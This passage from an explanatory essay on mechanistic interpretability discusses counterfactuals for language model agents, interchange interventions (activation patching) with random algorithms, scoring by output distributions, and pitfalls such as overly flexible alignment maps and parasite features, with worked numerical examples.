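The paper raises this proposal but doesn't develop it, for three reasons. A suitable low-level SCM may not exist. Even if it does, nobody has decided exactly which microscopic states count as "inflation" or "a civil war", so there may be no stable state map. The proposal also needs a theory of interventions such as "set U to 2 or 3", and Pearl concluded that precise probabilities for these require ad hoc assumptions. The paper instead defines counterfactuals directly in the random high-level model and proves this definition equivalent to the rule behind the fresh-run theorem.

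### Keeping the meaning instead of the token

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, keep the noise but attach it to the meaning of an output instead of its tokens. In their example, a language model playing a text adventure meets a bear and picks option 2 from a numbered list, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to confront the animal. Keeping the token noise makes the model more likely to pick option 2 with the lion too, although its original choice was cautious.

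Their method introduces a variable for the relevant meaning, here whether an action is cautious or courageous, and works in three steps:

1. Use the observed meaning to infer the noise behind it.
2. Use this noise to calculate the probability of each meaning in the new situation.
3. Draw a meaning from these probabilities, then an action from the model's distribution among actions with that meaning.

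Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model acts cautiously 80 per cent of the time with the bear and 50 per cent of the time with the lion. With the lion, options 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only option 2 is courageous. If a shared threshold determines the meaning, a cautious choice with the bear raises the probability of a cautious choice with the lion from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Splitting this between options 1 and 3 in their original proportions gives 0.375 and 0.25, and the probability of option 2 falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

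Pona and colleagues prove that averaging their counterfactuals over the noise gives the model's ordinary distribution in the new situation, which is not true of Beckers's stable rule. But when an action fully determines its meaning, as in the game they test, their formulas don't seem to produce the behaviour they describe. The noise attached to the meaning then has no effect, so observing the meaning gives no information about that noise, and the formulas reduce to a fresh run. The reported results require the noise to act on the overall probability of each meaning, as in the example above.

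They compared their method with token-level Gumbel noise on two writing tasks. In one, they altered GPT2-XL to make biographies of men resemble those of women, and the meaning to keep was the person's profession. In the other, they changed the last token of a Reddit comment, and the meaning to keep was the emotion of the text that followed. The table shows how often the most probable counterfactual meaning differed from the original.

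| Meaning and model | Noise attached to meaning | Noise attached to tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT2-XL | 4% | 40% |
| Emotion, GPT2-XL | 2% | 32% |
| Emotion, Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 37% |

These differences are large, but the test measures what the method is designed to preserve. When another language model chose the categories of meaning, the method still did better, but the meaning changed in 12 to 41 per cent of cases. The method also has to sample many outputs to estimate how likely each meaning is, whereas replaying token noise takes one run.

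Whether the meaning should stay the same depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants the same biography about a woman would keep the profession fixed. A researcher studying the side effects of the alteration would let it vary, because a change of profession is one of those effects.

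## Swapping activations in a network whose output is sampled: testing a random algorithm as an explanation

Treating a language model as an SCM over tokens leaves out how the network computes the token probabilities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this by looking for simple algorithms that describe what happens inside a network. The algorithm is the high-level model, and the network is the low-level model, whose variables are activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce. The usual test compares single answers from the network and the algorithm, which works badly if the algorithm makes random choices.

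### Copying an activation from one run into another

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) explain the test with a task about shapes. The input is two pairs of shapes. The correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y1), whether the second pair matches (Y2), and then whether Y1 equals Y2.

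To test whether certain neurons represent Y1, a researcher takes two inputs, called the base and the source:

1. Run the network on the source, here (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), and record the activations of those neurons.
2. Run the network on the base, here (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), but overwrite the same neurons with the recorded activations.
3. Make the corresponding change in the algorithm, by giving Y1 the value it has for the source.
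4. Compare the two outputs.

Only one pair matches in each input, so the correct output is False for both. But after the change, the algorithm combines an unmatched first pair from the source with an unmatched second pair from the base, so it outputs True. If the network also outputs True, this is evidence that the neurons represent Y1.

This operation is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm exactly. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 81³ = 531,441 ways to choose a base input and separate sources for Y1 and Y2. The network and the algorithm give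 the same output for all of them.

Whatever activations an input produces are assigned the value that the algorithm computes for that input, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which activations mean "the pair matches". If two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm computes different values for them, this assignment fails, and the algorithm is not an abstraction under that choice of neurons. The test covers only activations that some input produces, so Lorenz and Tull class agreement under interchange interventions as a weaker condition than constructive abstraction.

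### Why matching answers fails for a random algorithm

The final layer of a language model gives each token a number called a logit, from which the model computes the token probabilities. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) counts an interchange intervention on a language model as successful if the token with the highest logit is the algorithm's answer. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside language models, also uses deterministic algorithms and checks whether the model's output matches the algorithm's.

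Suppose that, after some intervention, the algorithm answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 (invented numbers). The table compares the algorithm with four networks.

| Network's probability of A | Same top answer | Agreement of independent samples | Total variation distance | Agreement with a shared random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | Yes | 50.4% | 0.19 | 81% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 58% | 0 | 100% |
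| 0.90 | Yes | 66% | 0.20 | 80% |
| 1.00 | Yes | 70% | 0.30 | 70% |

All four networks have the same top answer as the algorithm, so interchange intervention accuracy would be perfect for each of them. Drawing a sample from each side and checking whether they match is worse, because it favours the wrong network. If the network answers A with probability q, the samples agree with probability

0.7·q + 0.3·(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4·q

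This score rises with q, so a network that always answers A gets 70 per cent, while one that matches the probabilities exactly gets 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent. A researcher who chose between explanations by this score would prefer ones that make the network too certain.

The standard method for finding where a network represents a variable, distributed alignment search (DAS), has less trouble with randomness. It learns a rotation of the activations such that swapping some of the rotated coordinates has the effect that the algorithm predicts. During training, the loss is −log of the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer. If one drew that answer at random from the algorithm above, the average loss would be

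−0.7·log q − 0.3·log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.51 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. The training objective would therefore favour the correct probability, and only the final score would need to change.

### Scoring probabilities

One remedy is to treat the output distribution as the algorithm's output. The algorithm then outputs the number 0.7 instead of A or B, and both models are deterministic. The network's number will rarely equal the algorithm's exactly, so the score has to measure how far apart they are. Geiger and colleagues define a general score that allows this, in which the researcher chooses how to compare outcomes, how often to test each intervention, and whether to report an average or another statistic. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case that gives 1 for equal outputs and 0 for different ones, and averages the results.

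Another remedy is to keep A and B as the possible outputs and compare the network's output distribution with the algorithm's after each intervention. This gives the same result for a single output token, but it also works for algorithms with random intermediate steps or several outputs, where the joint distribution matters. Méloux and colleagues describe such a version of their error measure, which averages over the noise and then applies a divergence such as KL.

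Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, already train with a comparison of this kind, although between two networks. To explain the decisions of a classifier that takes images and text as input, they train a second classifier to respond to interchange interventions as the original does, using the KL divergence between the two output distributions as the loss. In a made-up example, the original gives three classes the probabilities 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 after an intervention, and the copy gives 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. Both favour the same class, so comparing only their top answers would show no error, but the total variation distance between the distributions is 0.20.

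As with the coin-toss prompts, the comparison has to be made separately for each pair of base and source inputs, because errors can cancel out in an average over all pairs.

For long outputs, computing the whole distribution may be impractical, so researchers must sample. They can correct for chance by also measuring how often each model agrees with itself across two independent runs. If the network matches the algorithm perfectly, agreement is 58 per cent in all three comparisons. A network that always answers A agrees with itself 100 per cent of the time, while the algorithm agrees with itself 58 per cent of the time, for an average of 79 per cent. The network and the algorithm agree with each other only 70 per cent of the time. The gap of 9 percentage points is the square of the difference between their probabilities of answering A, (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. This is half the square of the maximum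 mean discrepancy, one of the divergences that the software by Méloux and colleagues supports.

The remaining remedy is to give both models the same random number u, which couples their samples. The last column of the table assumes that each model outputs A when u is below its probability of A. If the algorithm instead output A when u is above 0.3, even the network with the right probability would agree with it only 40 per cent of the time. Comparing the distributions is simpler if the aim is only to test probabilities.

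### Where a random choice can be inside the network

An algorithm might also make a random choice before it produces any output. The definitions of the two models determine whether the network's activations can contain such a choice. The derivation below is not a published result.

Suppose we prompt a language model for a fruit and its colour, and it writes "red apple" with probability 0.7 and "green pear" with probability 0.3. Each word is one token. A natural explanation is that the model chooses a fruit F and then writes its colour and name.

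Before the sampler draws the first token, the network has processed only the prompt x. Its activations are a function of the prompt, f(x), provided that the network has no random parts of its own. Any high-level variable Z that depends only on these activations therefore has the form

Z = τ_Z(f(x))

If the high-level model keeps the whole prompt, Z has the same value in every run with that prompt, so it can't be "apple" in 70 per cent of runs and "pear" in the others. The activations can represent the probability of each fruit, but not the result of the draw, which happens later.

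The choice F can exist before the first token only if the state map drops some detail of the prompt. Suppose 70 per cent of users write "name a fruit" and always get a red apple, while the others write "name one fruit" and always get a green pear. If the high-level model represents both wordings as the same request, F is random at the high level, although the wording determines it at the low level. Otherwise, F has to correspond to a sampled token, or to activations that the network computes after reading it.

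Repeating the exact prompt with new random numbers shows whether the wording or the sampler determines the choice of fruit. The fruit stays the same in every run if the wording determines it, and varies between runs if the sampler does.

Both sources can contribute. Suppose the first wording gives an apple with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.4, and 60 per cent of users choose the first. The overall probability is still 0.6·0.9 + 0.4·0.4 = 0.7, and the variance of the outcome (1 for an apple, 0 for a pear) is 0.7·0.3 = 0.21. The sampler contributes the average variance within a wording, 0.6·0.09 + 0.4·0.24 = 0.15, and the difference between the wordings contributes the remaining 0.06. Only this 0.06 can come from a choice that the activations contain before the first token.

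### Choosing the fruit or the colour first

The derivation also limits how one token can be related to the next. In the "fruit first" algorithm, F causes both words, so forcing the first word to be "green" doesn't affect the fruit, and the algorithm would write "green apple" in 70 per cent of runs. A "colour first" algorithm draws the colour and then chooses a fruit to match, so it always writes "green pear" after a forced "green".

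With the whole prompt fixed, the language model matches "colour first", because forcing "green" has the same effect as sampling it, and "pear" always follows. "Fruit first" is wrong if the high-level model treats the two words as separate variables and someone can force the first word. It becomes correct if the high-level model merges them into one variable with the values "red apple" and "green pear".

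"Fruit first" can also be correct if the choice comes from the wording. After "name a fruit", a forced "green" might lead to "green apple", because the prompt is still part of the network's input. But the high-level model omits the wording, which may then be a hidden common cause that directly affects both F and the later words. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* also describes this side effect of losing detail. If a researcher copies the activations for F from another prompt, the base prompt's wording may still influence the output.

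Sampling also complicates interchange interventions on later activations. If the source run includes a sampled colour, activations computed after that token depend on which colour the sampler drew, whereas in a deterministic network they depend only on the source input. The researcher therefore has to record the colour and give it to the algorithm. If the algorithm drew its own colour for the source, the two colours would match in only 58 per cent of cases, even if the explanation were correct.

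### Maps that make any algorithm fit

An algorithm can also get a high score because the researcher has too much freedom in relating activations to its variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider alignment maps, which convert the activations of a layer into new coordinates before the swap. They prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network that meets five assumptions:

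- There are only countably many inputs, as with finite texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough map can extract any variable that the algorithm calculates from it. The network can also produce every output, so the map can be chosen so that each swap creates activations that lead to the right answer. The map then performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

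The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained maps and tested them on new examples, comparing linear maps with flexible non-linear ones (invertible neural networks).

For the task with two pairs, Sutter and colleagues used a small network that was more than 99 per cent accurate. With linear maps, the scores for algorithms that first check whether one or both pairs match fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, these scores were almost perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps scored above 80 per cent even on untrained networks with random weights. But an algorithm that copies the first object scored only about 50 per cent with every type of map. They suggest that their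 non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence names two people, one of whom then gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm uses the order of the names. Only the two larger sizes learned the task, but non-linear maps reached perfect scores on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but the most flexible map scored almost perfectly before and throughout training. Scores with linear maps rose as the model learned the task.

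A perfect score with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that the network follows the algorithm. The theorem covers deterministic algorithms, and Sutter and colleagues leave random ones to future work, but comparing distributions would probably not solve the problem. If some set of activations gives A a probability of 0.7, a flexible map can make a swap produce those activations as easily as activations that make A the top answer.

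Random algorithms may even be easier to fit than deterministic ones. The activations identify the exact prompt, so a flexible map could extract an irrelevant property of it, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the high-level model omits that property, its value looks like a random choice that the network made before the first token.

### Linear maps can mislead as well

Restricting researchers to linear maps rules out many, but not all, of these false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give an example with an ordinary English language model, which writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no connection to anything later in the network, so the model's output can't depend on it.

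An alignment map can still combine the extra neuron with the direction in activation space that controls the verb. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", while the verb direction is −0.5 for both, and that the model writes "are" if the verb direction is above 0. The map replaces these two coordinates with their sum and their difference. Copying the sum from "the woman" into the run for "the man" raises it by 2 and leaves the difference unchanged, so both original coordinates rise by 1. The verb direction goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model writes "the man are". This makes it look as though the subject's gender controls the verb, although it never does in a normal run.

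*Parasite Features* calls such a combination a parasite feature. One direction separates the inputs and another changes the output, but the model doesn't normally connect the two. Real models can have natural directions that play the same role as the artificial neuron. DAS found parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and adding two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

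It is harder to define when two directions in a real network are unconnected. The paper acknowledges this and proposes conditions that should be sufficient in general. The example with the added neuron avoids the difficulty because that neuron has no outgoing connections.

Comparing probabilities wouldn't detect a parasite feature either. One direction might separate two wordings of the fruit prompt while another controls the probability of "red". If a map combined the two directions, a swap could change this probability from 0.3 to 0.7, as a false algorithm predicted.

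### Detecting deliberately wrong explanations

A good score should also reject explanations that are known to be wrong. Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures on simulated systems with known high-level explanations. Some of the systems were transformers, the type of network behind most language models, whose weights they had compiled from a written program. They also built six small tests, each with a correct explanation and a subtly wrong one, and ran every measure 100 times on both.

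Interchange intervention accuracy distinguished the correct explanation from the wrong one in only two of the six tests. It depends only on the final output, so an explanation can be wrong about intermediate variables and still score perfectly. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises the score for the same reason.

Their own measure, the causal abstraction error, passed all six tests. It can intervene on several variables at once, and it compares intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also randomly changes the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. If these parts are irrelevant, the high-level variables shouldn't change. Versions without this step failed two of the tests. The same researchers designed the measure and the tests, so the result needs independent confirmation, but the failures of interchange intervention accuracy don't depend on how good the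 new measure is.

Checking the omitted parts would be useful for random algorithms if the score compares probabilities. Changing a neuron that looks irrelevant might reduce the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.55 without changing the top answer, and a score that compares only top answers would miss this.

The number of interventions needed to detect a wrong explanation depends on how often it fails. In one experiment, the compiled transformers ranked the tokens in a list by size. The wrong explanation failed only when the first token was the smallest, which happens in one in ten lists of ten tokens. Detecting it with 95 per cent probability took about 2.5 interventions per token, or about 25 for a list of ten.

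This can take much more computation when outputs are sampled. Distinguishing a probability of 0.7 from 0.51 by counting answers takes about 80 runs for each intervention, at the 5 per cent significance level and with a 95 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Reading the token probabilities avoids these repeated runs when the output is a single token.

### An experiment that still has to be done

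No published experiment appears to have used interchange interventions to test an algorithm with random variables as an explanation of a language model. Méloux and colleagues' software can handle random high-level models, but they report results only for deterministic ones. Chang and colleagues come close, because they usually compare token probabilities before and after each swap when they search for promising activations. But their final score uses only the top token, and they warn that a high score doesn't prove the abstraction is exact.

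A loaded coin would make a simple first test. The prompt states the coin's bias, and the proposed algorithm reads the bias, stores it and uses it to set the probability of "Heads". Suppose the network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.80 when the prompt says 90 per cent and 0.35 when it says 20 per cent (again invented numbers). The algorithm can use these probabilities in place of the stated ones, so the test works even though the network doesn't follow the stated bias accurately.

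The researcher takes the activations that supposedly store the bias in the run for the 20 per cent prompt and copies them into the run for the 90 per cent prompt. If the explanation is right, the probability of "Heads" should fall from 0.80 to 0.35. If it falls only to 0.45, the most likely answer is "Tails", as predicted, but the probability of "Heads" is 0.10 higher than predicted, so the copied activations don't account for the whole effect.

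The researcher could guard against false matches by fitting the alignment map on some biases and wordings and testing it on others. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how much of the score the map alone can produce.
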